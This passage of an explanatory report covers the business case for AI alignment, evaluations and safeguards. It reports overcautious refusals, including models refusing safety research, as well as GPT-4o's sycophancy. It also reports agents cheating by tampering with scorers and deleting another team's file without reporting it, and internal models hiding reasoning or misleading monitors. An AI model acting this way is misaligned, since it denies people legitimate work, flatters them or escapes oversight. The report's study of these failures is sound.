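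Critics also point out that even if most alignment work improved today's products, a safe version of a very powerful AI could still be harder to build than a dangerous one. Training on human approval teaches a model to avoid behavior that people recognize as bad, but a more capable model might do harm that they don't recognize. Alignment work that improves the product also still has a cost if the developer could gain more by spending the money on something else.

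### Lost reasoning and needless refusals

To measure the alignment tax cleanly, researchers need two versions of one model that differ only in alignment training. Huang and colleagues came close in *Safety Tax* (2025), where they took open models that had already learned to reason step by step before answering and trained them to refuse harmful requests. The models became safer but did worse on reasoning tests. Their scores fell more when the training examples went almost straight to a refusal than when the examples included safe reasoning, so part of the tax came from the choice of examples.

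OpenAI's results for o1-preview, a reasoning model released in September 2024, look more encouraging. Against the most effective tenth of attempts to trick it into harmful answers, it scored 0.84 out of 1 for safety, while the older GPT-4o scored 0.22. It also answered slightly more of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. AE Studio credits the improvement to rewarding each step of the model's reasoning, but OpenAI had not said whether it used that method. The two models also differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show whether the safety training made o1-preview less useful, or by how much.

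Needless refusals make a product worse in a way customers notice. A programmer who asks how to "kill" a process only wants to stop a program, but a badly trained model may refuse because the question sounds violent. A test that counts only refusals of harmful requests would give a perfect score to a model that refuses everything.

In *Toward a safer future* (2026), Artificial Analysis, which publishes comparisons of AI models, describes an index that tries to avoid this problem. The index combines five evaluations and gives each model credit for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones on the same subjects, with more weight on the refusals. Artificial Analysis began with harms that almost everyone condemns and left out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgment. It tests commercial models through their developers' own services and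 open models without additional safety filters. A buyer can use the index to choose between products, but it doesn't measure the alignment tax, because the models differ in much more than their alignment training.

Refusals can also get in the way of safety work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part in safety-related research tasks. Such refusals slow down alignment research at a company that wants AI to help with it.

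### AI agents that search for alignment methods

Even if the alignment tax stays positive, developers are more likely to accept it when it is small. One way to reduce it is to have AI do the alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten failures that researchers already knew how to measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents worked on open models with roughly 2 billion to 7 billion parameters.

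For each failure, some agents first surveyed earlier research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one AI chip, and submitted the result to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their results and built on one another's code. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, so most methods trained the small model on a selection of its own outputs.

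Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed, averaged over three to five tests. They used the geometric mean, which is found by multiplying the numbers together and taking a root, so a method had to improve the model's behavior on every test to score above zero. If a method closes 40% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average is 27% but the geometric mean is zero.

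The best methods reduced all ten failures, improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In two runs on sycophancy, though, the full team of agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. They counted damage as clear only if the new score's uncertainty range lay entirely below the original model's. A method could therefore pass despite a small loss in one of these abilities, or a large loss in one they didn't test, such as programming. The results rule out large losses in the three tested abilities, but they don't show that the methods preserved or improved them.

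Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety also proposed methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher $150, so running five agents for that long would have cost about $130, excluding the AI chips, while one eight-hour human idea could cost $1,200. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' winning score was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have done well by luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. They also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts and excluded those results.

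An experiment on a much stronger model is more relevant to commercial products. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. This time the researchers also rejected methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests. The best method scored 65% in an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. It used about 2,400 training examples, while some published methods for other models use hundreds of thousands or more.

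This suggests that part of alignment training could become much cheaper. It doesn't show that Anthropic could have released the model sooner, because the experiment covered only the ten failures, and Anthropic's own training had to address others too. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. Two of the three researchers were affiliated with Anthropic, which would benefit commercially if customers believed its models can do this work.

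### Research without a reliable score

The agents could improve their methods because a program scored every attempt. Much alignment research has no such score. To decide whether a plan for detecting deception in future models is worth six months' work, someone has to predict how those models will behave.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI can make this kind of judgment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers scored at least two points apart with strong confidence, and a model has to pick the proposal they preferred in each pair. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60%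 of the time.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would average 50% and score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 tests, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Skill at other work doesn't seem to guarantee this kind of judgment, though a test this small can't rank the models reliably.

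The comparison with people is less certain than it looks. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before their discussions, and the models could not discuss anything. In an online exchange about *TASTE*, one of its creators conceded that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another commenter estimated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the models couldn't search the web.

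*IdeaTaste* (2026), another test of research judgment, reached a similar conclusion. It had AI agents read a research area's literature up to the end of 2025 and propose new projects, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers published in that area in 2026. The agents were reasonably good at finding the topics people worked on, but much worse at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts who compared the proposals with the papers, without knowing which was which, rated the AI proposals lower, and the gap was largest for expected chance of success.

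Cheaper research could therefore lower the alignment tax unevenly. Developers can use agents to reduce flattery or needless refusals, which have tests and which customers notice. Failures that nobody has seen yet have no tests to improve on. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempted fix would take far longer than 30 minutes. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

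## Evaluations that catch faults before users do

The AI agents that searched for alignment methods relied on evaluations to score each attempt. Developers also use evaluations to decide whether a new version of a commercial product is ready for users.

### The evaluation cycle

Suppose a shop wants a chatbot to refund purchases made in the past 30 days and refuse older ones. Anthropic's advice to teams that build AI agents leads to a cycle like this:

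1. The team describes the behavior precisely enough that two experts would independently agree on whether the chatbot had passed.
2. It writes cases. Between 20 and 50 are enough to start with, preferably based on real failures. Some should call for a refusal, because a chatbot tested only on valid requests could pass by refunding everyone.
3. It runs the new version on every case several times, starting each run from a clean copy of the shop's records.
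4. It grades the runs. A program can check whether the refund appears in the records, since the chatbot may announce a refund that it never made. A language model can judge politeness, with people checking some of its verdicts.
5. It compares the scores with those of the previous version and reads the conversations that failed.
6. It repairs the faults and runs the cases again, or releases the new version. Cases that the chatbot now handles reliably stay in the set to catch relapses.

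If the old version passed 45 of 50 cases and the new one passes 42, the pass rate has fallen by six percentage points. But the new version may be no worse, because the standard error of that difference, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is about 6.7 points. With 1,000 cases, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, and a six-point fall would almost certainly be real. Anthropic considers small sets adequate early in a product's development because each change then tends to have a large effect.

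A chatbot with a respectable average score can still be unreliable. If it gets a case right 75% of the time, it will get that case right three times in a row only 42% of the time.

Sometimes a low score comes from faults in the test. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected 96.12 when the correct answer was listed as 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. With those problems fixed and a less restrictive setup, the model scored 95%. A team that trusted the 42% score might have postponed a release to repair faults that the model didn't have.

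### Money, time and staff

Running a model through hundreds of long tasks can be expensive. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), a paper on cheaper testing, one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, costs several hundred dollars. A pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, a related set that includes images, costs more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three leading models. Development can involve dozens of passes, and two dozen at $2,200 each would cost about $53,000.

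The choice of model makes a large difference to the cost of an evaluation. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) gave agents long research and development tasks, which cost an average of $89.90 each with Claude Opus 4.7, $16.50 with GPT-5.5 and about $4 with the two cheapest models. *ScrapeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents obey the law when they collect data from websites, cost $7,815.90 in total for six models.

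Some tests also take a long time. *MacAgentBench* (2026) reports that running open models on 676 desktop tasks, with three sets of supporting software, took one to two weeks on 8 to 16 Nvidia H200 chips. More chips would shorten the wait, because tasks can run at the same time.

These are researchers' costs, and most of the dollar figures are based on public prices. A developer testing its own model doesn't pay another company's markup, but it may test many more versions.

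Staff time is harder to estimate. Anthropic found that evaluations worked best when a dedicated team maintained the shared software while product teams wrote most of the test cases. It reports that Bolt, a company whose agent builds apps, took three months to create an evaluation system, but it doesn't say how many people worked on it.

Automated tests can run while programming continues, so they may barely delay a release. Checks that need people are slower. In an A/B test, some users get the new version while others keep the old one, and Anthropic says such a test can take days or weeks to produce a clear result.

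### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used automated evaluations, expert testers and an A/B test before one release, and still had to withdraw it within days. On April 24, 2025, it began giving ChatGPT users an updated GPT-4o model that turned out to be sycophantic, flattering people, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. OpenAI published a first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29 and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), three days later.

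In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In its second, it described several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of its users, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and it believes these changes together weakened the main one, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

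A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, 7.7 to 6.3. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5, and training makes flattery more likely. The flattering answer scores higher whenever the main signal has less than two-thirds of the weight. OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.

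Before the release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions, but released it because of the positive signals from users.

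OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but the company had no release test for it. The A/B test was a poor substitute. An A/B test, like a staged rollout, limits the number of people exposed to a fault, but people who enjoy flattery are unlikely to report it as a fault.

The new version reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

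### A rollback compared with a respin

A chip maker can't recover from a fault this quickly. Intel had already corrected the design of its Cougar Point chip when it announced the recall, but it still expected to wait about a month for new chips and spend about $700 million on repairs and replacements. OpenAI doesn't say what its rollback cost, but it didn't have to replace any hardware.

The difference affects how much checking is worthwhile. If a team can fail only once and R, the time it takes to recover, is one day, an automated test that adds an hour saves time only if it lowers the chance of failure by more than about four percentage points. A week-long trial with volunteers could never save time, even if it prevented a certain failure. If R is three months, as a chip delay might be, the same trial saves time if it lowers the chance of failure by more than about eight points.

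One day is too short an R if the aim is a lasting release of the update's improvements. The rollback removed those too, so OpenAI would have had to make a corrected update to restore them. OpenAI doesn't report how long that took, but if it took four weeks, the volunteer trial would break even at 25 points.

Restoring the old model also didn't help people who had already acted on bad advice. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a fault that lasted a few days could affect many of them.

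In response, OpenAI began adding quick sycophancy evaluations to its release process and planned a slower "alpha" phase before some releases, in which volunteers would try the new version and give feedback. It also promised to block releases over deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when the only evidence was indirect or subjective and the A/B test looked good. Blocking on such evidence will sometimes delay a sound version, but OpenAI seems to have decided that avoiding another faulty release was worth some delay.

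### Cheating by AI agents

It can be harder for a user to notice that an agent cheated on a task it carried out alone than to notice flattery in a chatbot's reply. The AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, on December 1, 2026. It includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated.

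Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

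| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

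The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but some of the smaller gaps may be. Faisal gives an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which covers nearly the whole gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon.

An average can also hide a specific weakness. A model that always cheated in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. A company could avoid the first model's problem by not giving it that kind of task. Gray Swan publishes results for each test environment, so buyers can look for such patterns.

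Buyers can't judge a model by its developer, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The ranking also depends on the risk. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, says that two other Gemini 4 models did best when attackers hid instructions in material an agent would read.

Definitions of cheating vary too. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It uses a language model to search for such behavior, and treats the rates as lower bounds because the search may miss some cases. Its rates are therefore not directly comparable with Gray Swan's.

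### Whether customers notice

Much of this cheating would be hard for a customer to see. In the storage example, the person who gave the instruction gets the extra space, and another team loses its file. An agent that tampers with a scoring program can make unfinished work look complete.

Users notice some misbehavior. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. The model labeled 217 as reward hacking, a form of cheating, and 1,566 as overeagerness. The project warns that the reports are unverified. They also come from sites popular with programmers, and nobody knows how many tasks went well, so they can't show which models cheat most.

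Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch he hoped the tracker would start a "race to the top", with AI companies competing on safety as well as capability. That would require customers to choose models partly by their safety scores. The tracker is too new to have measurably affected sales. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it could gain business from such a race.

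The independent study *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how companies choose models. It draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 agents and a survey of people working on 86 agents in regular or pilot use. The interviewed teams usually tried the most powerful models available to them and picked the one that worked best in their own product. Cheating would count against a model if it visibly spoiled the work, but a team that checked only whether tasks appeared finished might prefer a model that cheats.

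In the survey, 80% of respondents said they used agents to increase productivity, while 12% mentioned reducing risk. So the most persuasive argument for a model that cheats less may be that its work needs less checking and redoing. Gray Swan's rates don't measure how much time less checking and redoing would save.

### From trial to regular use

Anthropic's examples from other companies are weak evidence that evaluations speed up a first release. Bolt built its evaluations after its agent was already widely used, so they could only have helped with later changes. Descript, which makes video-editing software, switched from manual grading to grading by language models and now regularly tests for quality and regressions. Anthropic doesn't say how long Descript's releases took before or after the change.

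Anthropic also describes how an evaluation can mislead a team about a new model. Qodo, a code review company, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because the company's tests required short, single-step answers and didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks. Qodo had to develop new tests to see the improvement.

Pan and colleagues found that 74% of the deployed agents depended mainly on people to evaluate them. They also report that 75% of teams used no formal benchmarks, because suitable ones were scarce and hard to create, and relied on A/B tests or expert feedback instead. Companies can evidently deploy an agent without an elaborate set of automated tests.

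Many of these teams limited what the agent could do. In the survey, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Interviewed teams described releasing agents to their own employees first, where mistakes mattered less and more people could supervise. Such limits let a company start sooner, but the supervision takes up some of the labor the agent was supposed to save. Better evaluations might let a company relax the limits earlier. Reliability was the teams' biggest development problem, but evaluation was also a problem, partly because feedback on results was slow.

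The study covered what teams had built, how they evaluated it and what gave them trouble, but it didn't measure how long they took to get from a trial to regular use. Its main analysis leaves out agents that never reached a pilot, so it would miss any projects that poor evaluation stopped before then. Neither Anthropic nor Pan and colleagues compared similar teams with and without good evaluations, so their work doesn't show whether, or by how much, evaluation shortens the path to regular use.

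The interviews do support part of Anthropic's claim about switching models. Some teams found that a newer model broke an agent that had worked well, and kept the old model running alongside the new one. Good tests could help a team find out what had broken. But Pan and colleagues add that evaluations, like prompts and supporting software, can become tied to one model's behavior. A team with such tests has to repair them before it can trust their results on the new model, which could use up some of the time that Anthropic says evaluations save.

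## Safeguards and evidence that permit a release

When a new model flatters people, its developer can go back to the old one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but a rollback can't undo help that a model has already given to someone planning a cyberattack. In 2026, developers withheld several finished models from the public because they lacked protection against misuse, and the US government delayed or withdrew others.

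### When the safeguards are the last thing to be ready

Suppose a developer finishes a model in week 10 and its safeguards in week 20, and testers then need four weeks to establish that the safeguards work. The release comes in week 24. Finishing the safeguards eight weeks sooner would move the release to week 16, whereas finishing the model five weeks sooner would not change the date. Assurance is the bottleneck here. As with aircraft software, speeding it up saves time even if it prevents no failure.

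The developer can also choose what kind of safeguard to wait for. A filter that blocks every question about viruses takes less time to build than one that can tell a student from someone making a weapon. The crude filter allows an earlier release, but it also blocks the student's questions.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used in Project Glasswing to search for security flaws, is the clearest example. In the model's system card, a public record of its tests, Anthropic reports that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In April 2026, the company restricted the model to a small group of partners for defensive work. It said it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse.

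On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier detects one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

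Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 on the same day as Fable 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards removed. Anthropic released Fable 5 widely and limited Mythos 5 to vetted organizations, which is good evidence that the safeguards mattered to its decision. It had also announced its condition for release two months earlier, so it did not invent the explanation afterwards.

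But other things had changed since April:

- **The model.** Fable 5 runs on a newer model than Mythos Preview and costs less than half as much to use. If the older model was also expensive to run, Anthropic might have struggled to serve it to everyone. Even in June, it planned to drop Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks unless it had enough computing capacity.
- **The defenders' head start.** By May 22, Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*. The head start was smaller than that number implies, because maintainers had repaired few of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them.
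- **Monitoring.** Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days so that it could look for misuse spread over many requests.

The safeguards were probably necessary for a general release in June, but they may not have been enough without a cheaper model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives one estimate of the time they saved. It explains that the company launched with almost all biology questions blocked because waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the release "by weeks or months".

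Anthropic introduced a more precise biology filter on August 7, 59 days after launching Fable 5. If it had waited for that filter, and the work had taken just as long, everyone would have received the model about two months later. The delay could have been longer, because engineers may have learned from real requests after the launch, or shorter, because they also had to deal with a government order that took the model offline for part of that time.

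### What the safeguards cost

A cautious filter stops many harmless requests because dangerous ones are rare. Suppose one biology question in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of the dangerous questions but wrongly stops 5% of the harmless ones. It would stop about 505 harmless questions for each dangerous one it catches. Cutting the false alarms by 85% would reduce that to about 76.

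Anthropic has published these figures for the real filters:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch of Fable 5 | The weaker model steps in during fewer than 5% of sessions |
| July 1 | New cybersecurity classifier | More false alarms in routine coding, with no figure |
| August 7 | More precise biology classifier | About 85% fewer switches to a weaker model on biology questions |
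| September 1 | Launch of Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Anthropic's coding tool |

The 5% figure includes both justified and needless interventions. It is also an average over all users, and a biologist would have encountered far more interventions than a novelist. Professional biology research still triggered the filter after August.

Part of the improvement in September came from a rule change. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the new version is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but not to write code that exploits them. A filter that no longer blocks a whole category of requests will intervene less often, even if it is no better at telling good requests from bad. Anthropic also acknowledges that Fable 5.1's safeguards are more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

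The Fable and Mythos versions share one model, so the difference between their scores is an unusually clean measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming by AI agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. For the next version, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% and 74.6% on a test of scientific work. These are different tests, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that the safeguards now reduce performance less.

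Outside testers found that the safeguards' effect on Fable 5's scores depends on how refusals are counted. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but still scored a record 53%. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when testers let Opus 4.8 answer the refused questions, but fell significantly when they counted refusals as failures. A security firm has to consider this difference, but a customer whose work rarely involves the blocked subjects can ignore it.

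Classifiers also need computing power. In January 2025, before it launched Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that classifiers guarding against help with weapons added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run a model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. A year later, it reported that a redesigned system added about 1% and refused about 0.05% of harmless requests. The launch announcements for the Fable models give no figure for computing power. Fable 5's filters cover more subjects than the earlier classifiers, so they may need a different amount.

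Anthropic also lost some of its users' trust for the sake of speed. It launched Fable 5 with certain safeguards that users couldn't see, then apologized two days later. In the apology, which Willison (2026) reposted, Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them for weaknesses. It had chosen hidden ones to release the model quickly, and called this "the wrong tradeoff".

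The data rule was unpopular with businesses too, and by September Anthropic was letting eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without the 30-day storage. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes the new models as a response to criticism about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals. So Anthropic had commercial reasons both to launch with crude safeguards and to refine them afterwards.

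### What developers' own policies require

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions required the company to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold that called for particular protections. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, gives more weight to an overall judgment. Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks from its models, and when it releases a much more capable model, it must explain how that model changes the latest report.

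The system card states that the policy did not require Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, and concludes that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic could therefore have released the model in April without breaking its own rules, and it alone decided when the safeguards were good enough. Its evidence was also becoming harder to judge, because Mythos Preview did so well on many objective tests that they no longer showed its limits. The company had to rely more on trends and its employees' impressions.

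The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

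By September 1, further evidence had led OpenAI to conclude that Astra did reach the critical threshold. It still announced that it would soon release the model broadly, because it could restrict the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities, which would initially be available only to trusted testers. An evaluation can also speed up a release in this way, by showing which capabilities need safeguards so that the developer doesn't have to withhold the whole model.

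### When the government decides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. According to hightechir's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directs national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and calls for a framework under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no mandatory license. Hightechir argues that the arrangement was never going to stay voluntary, partly because the government helps choose which partners get early access.

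A review of this kind delays a release only by the number of days it continues after everything else is ready. A 30-day review adds 10 days if officials receive the model 20 days before the developer finishes its own tests, and 30 days if they receive it on the day those tests end.

The government showed that it could also stop a model already on sale. On June 12, ten days after the order and three days after Fable 5's launch, it used export controls to prohibit foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report that someone could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the finding narrow and argues that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially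 halt new releases.

Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, outside firms, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US government had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards. The evidence from this testing did not prevent the withdrawal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an Axios report in which an official said the administration had already tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

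The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it. This case best supports the view that better safeguards and evidence shortened a government delay, because engineers responded to a specific objection and officials then withdrew it.

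The classifier may not have been decisive. Anthropic says the government's testers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. On June 26, the government had already let some US organizations resume using Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, so it evidently cared who was using a model as well as how well the filters worked. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research. The public record doesn't show which of these persuaded officials, or whether the withdrawal would have lasted longer without the classifier.

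OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 was smoother but also limited. Two White House offices asked the company to restrict the launch while the administration built its testing framework. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. On June 26, OpenAI offered a preview to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it had already spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in its safeguards, and that such a process should not become the long-term default.

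DW reported the end of the delay in the second week of July. OpenAI had continued testing during the preview, but the government was still working out its own procedure. Extra tests by a developer can't shorten such a wait unless officials have decided which results would satisfy them.

Aircraft manufacturers can plan their software checks around a published standard, but AI developers had less guidance in 2026. The Trump administration reportedly finalized its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered. Companies with access to it may be able to prepare the right evidence, but others have to guess what evidence they need.

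After the withdrawal, Anthropic proposed a common scale for rating the severity of methods that bypass a model's safeguards. Ratings would depend on how much a method adds to what people can already do, how many kinds of harmful task it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. With an agreed scale, a government could decide in advance which findings justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic would benefit from this, since it considers the reported finding minor, but the scale could also speed up action on a serious one.

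### Models that stay inside the company

Some developers now have models that more paperwork or a broader filter may not make safe enough to release. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published in Axios on November 24, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen sources described models that are far more powerful than the public ones and were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. They said some models hide their reasoning or write misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

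OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the start of one model's training to improve security. The sources are anonymous and the article gives no test results, so outsiders can't judge how dangerous the models are, but neither company denied the problem in its reply.

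If the sources are right, alignment research is the bottleneck for these models. Fable 5's filters are designed to stop people from misusing a model, and they can't be relied on to restrain a model that is itself trying to get around its restrictions. A company that found a dependable way to control such a model could sell something its competitors could not safely release, which is a strong commercial reason to pay for the research.

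A developer can still use a model that it holds back from release. Staff at Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, well before any customer had access, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic later reported heavy internal use for writing code and generating data. In August, the company described an even better model, Model 2, which employees also used heavily but which it had no plans to release. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026), so an unreleased model has not always failed a safety test.

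A company loses less by delaying a release if it can use the model internally, because computers that would have served customers can do research instead. This weakens the commercial pressure to develop the safeguards that a public release would need. Internal use also leaves the model working where it could do serious damage. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview considers the possibility that a model with access to the company's systems might tamper with them, for example by altering the results of safety research.

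## Customers, insurers and governments as buyers of assurance

A developer can use a withheld model internally, but sales depend on outside buyers. Some customers might pay more for a safe product, and some insurers might charge less to cover it. This gives the developer a commercial reason to invest in assurance only if these customers and insurers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one.

### The market for lemons

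In 1970, the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know more than buyers about the quality of what they sell. His main example was used cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. His reasoning also applies to AI agents. Suppose half the agents on sale are safe and half are unsafe, with these annual figures:

| | Safe agent | Unsafe agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value to a customer who knows which it is | $100,000 | $40,000 |
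| Cost to the supplier | $80,000 | $30,000 |

If customers can't tell safe agents from unsafe ones, an agent is worth $70,000 to them on average, so they won't pay more than that. A supplier of safe agents would lose $10,000 on each sale, so it stops selling them. Customers then realize that only unsafe agents are left and offer $40,000. No safe agents are sold, even though each would have been worth $20,000 more to a customer than it cost to supply.

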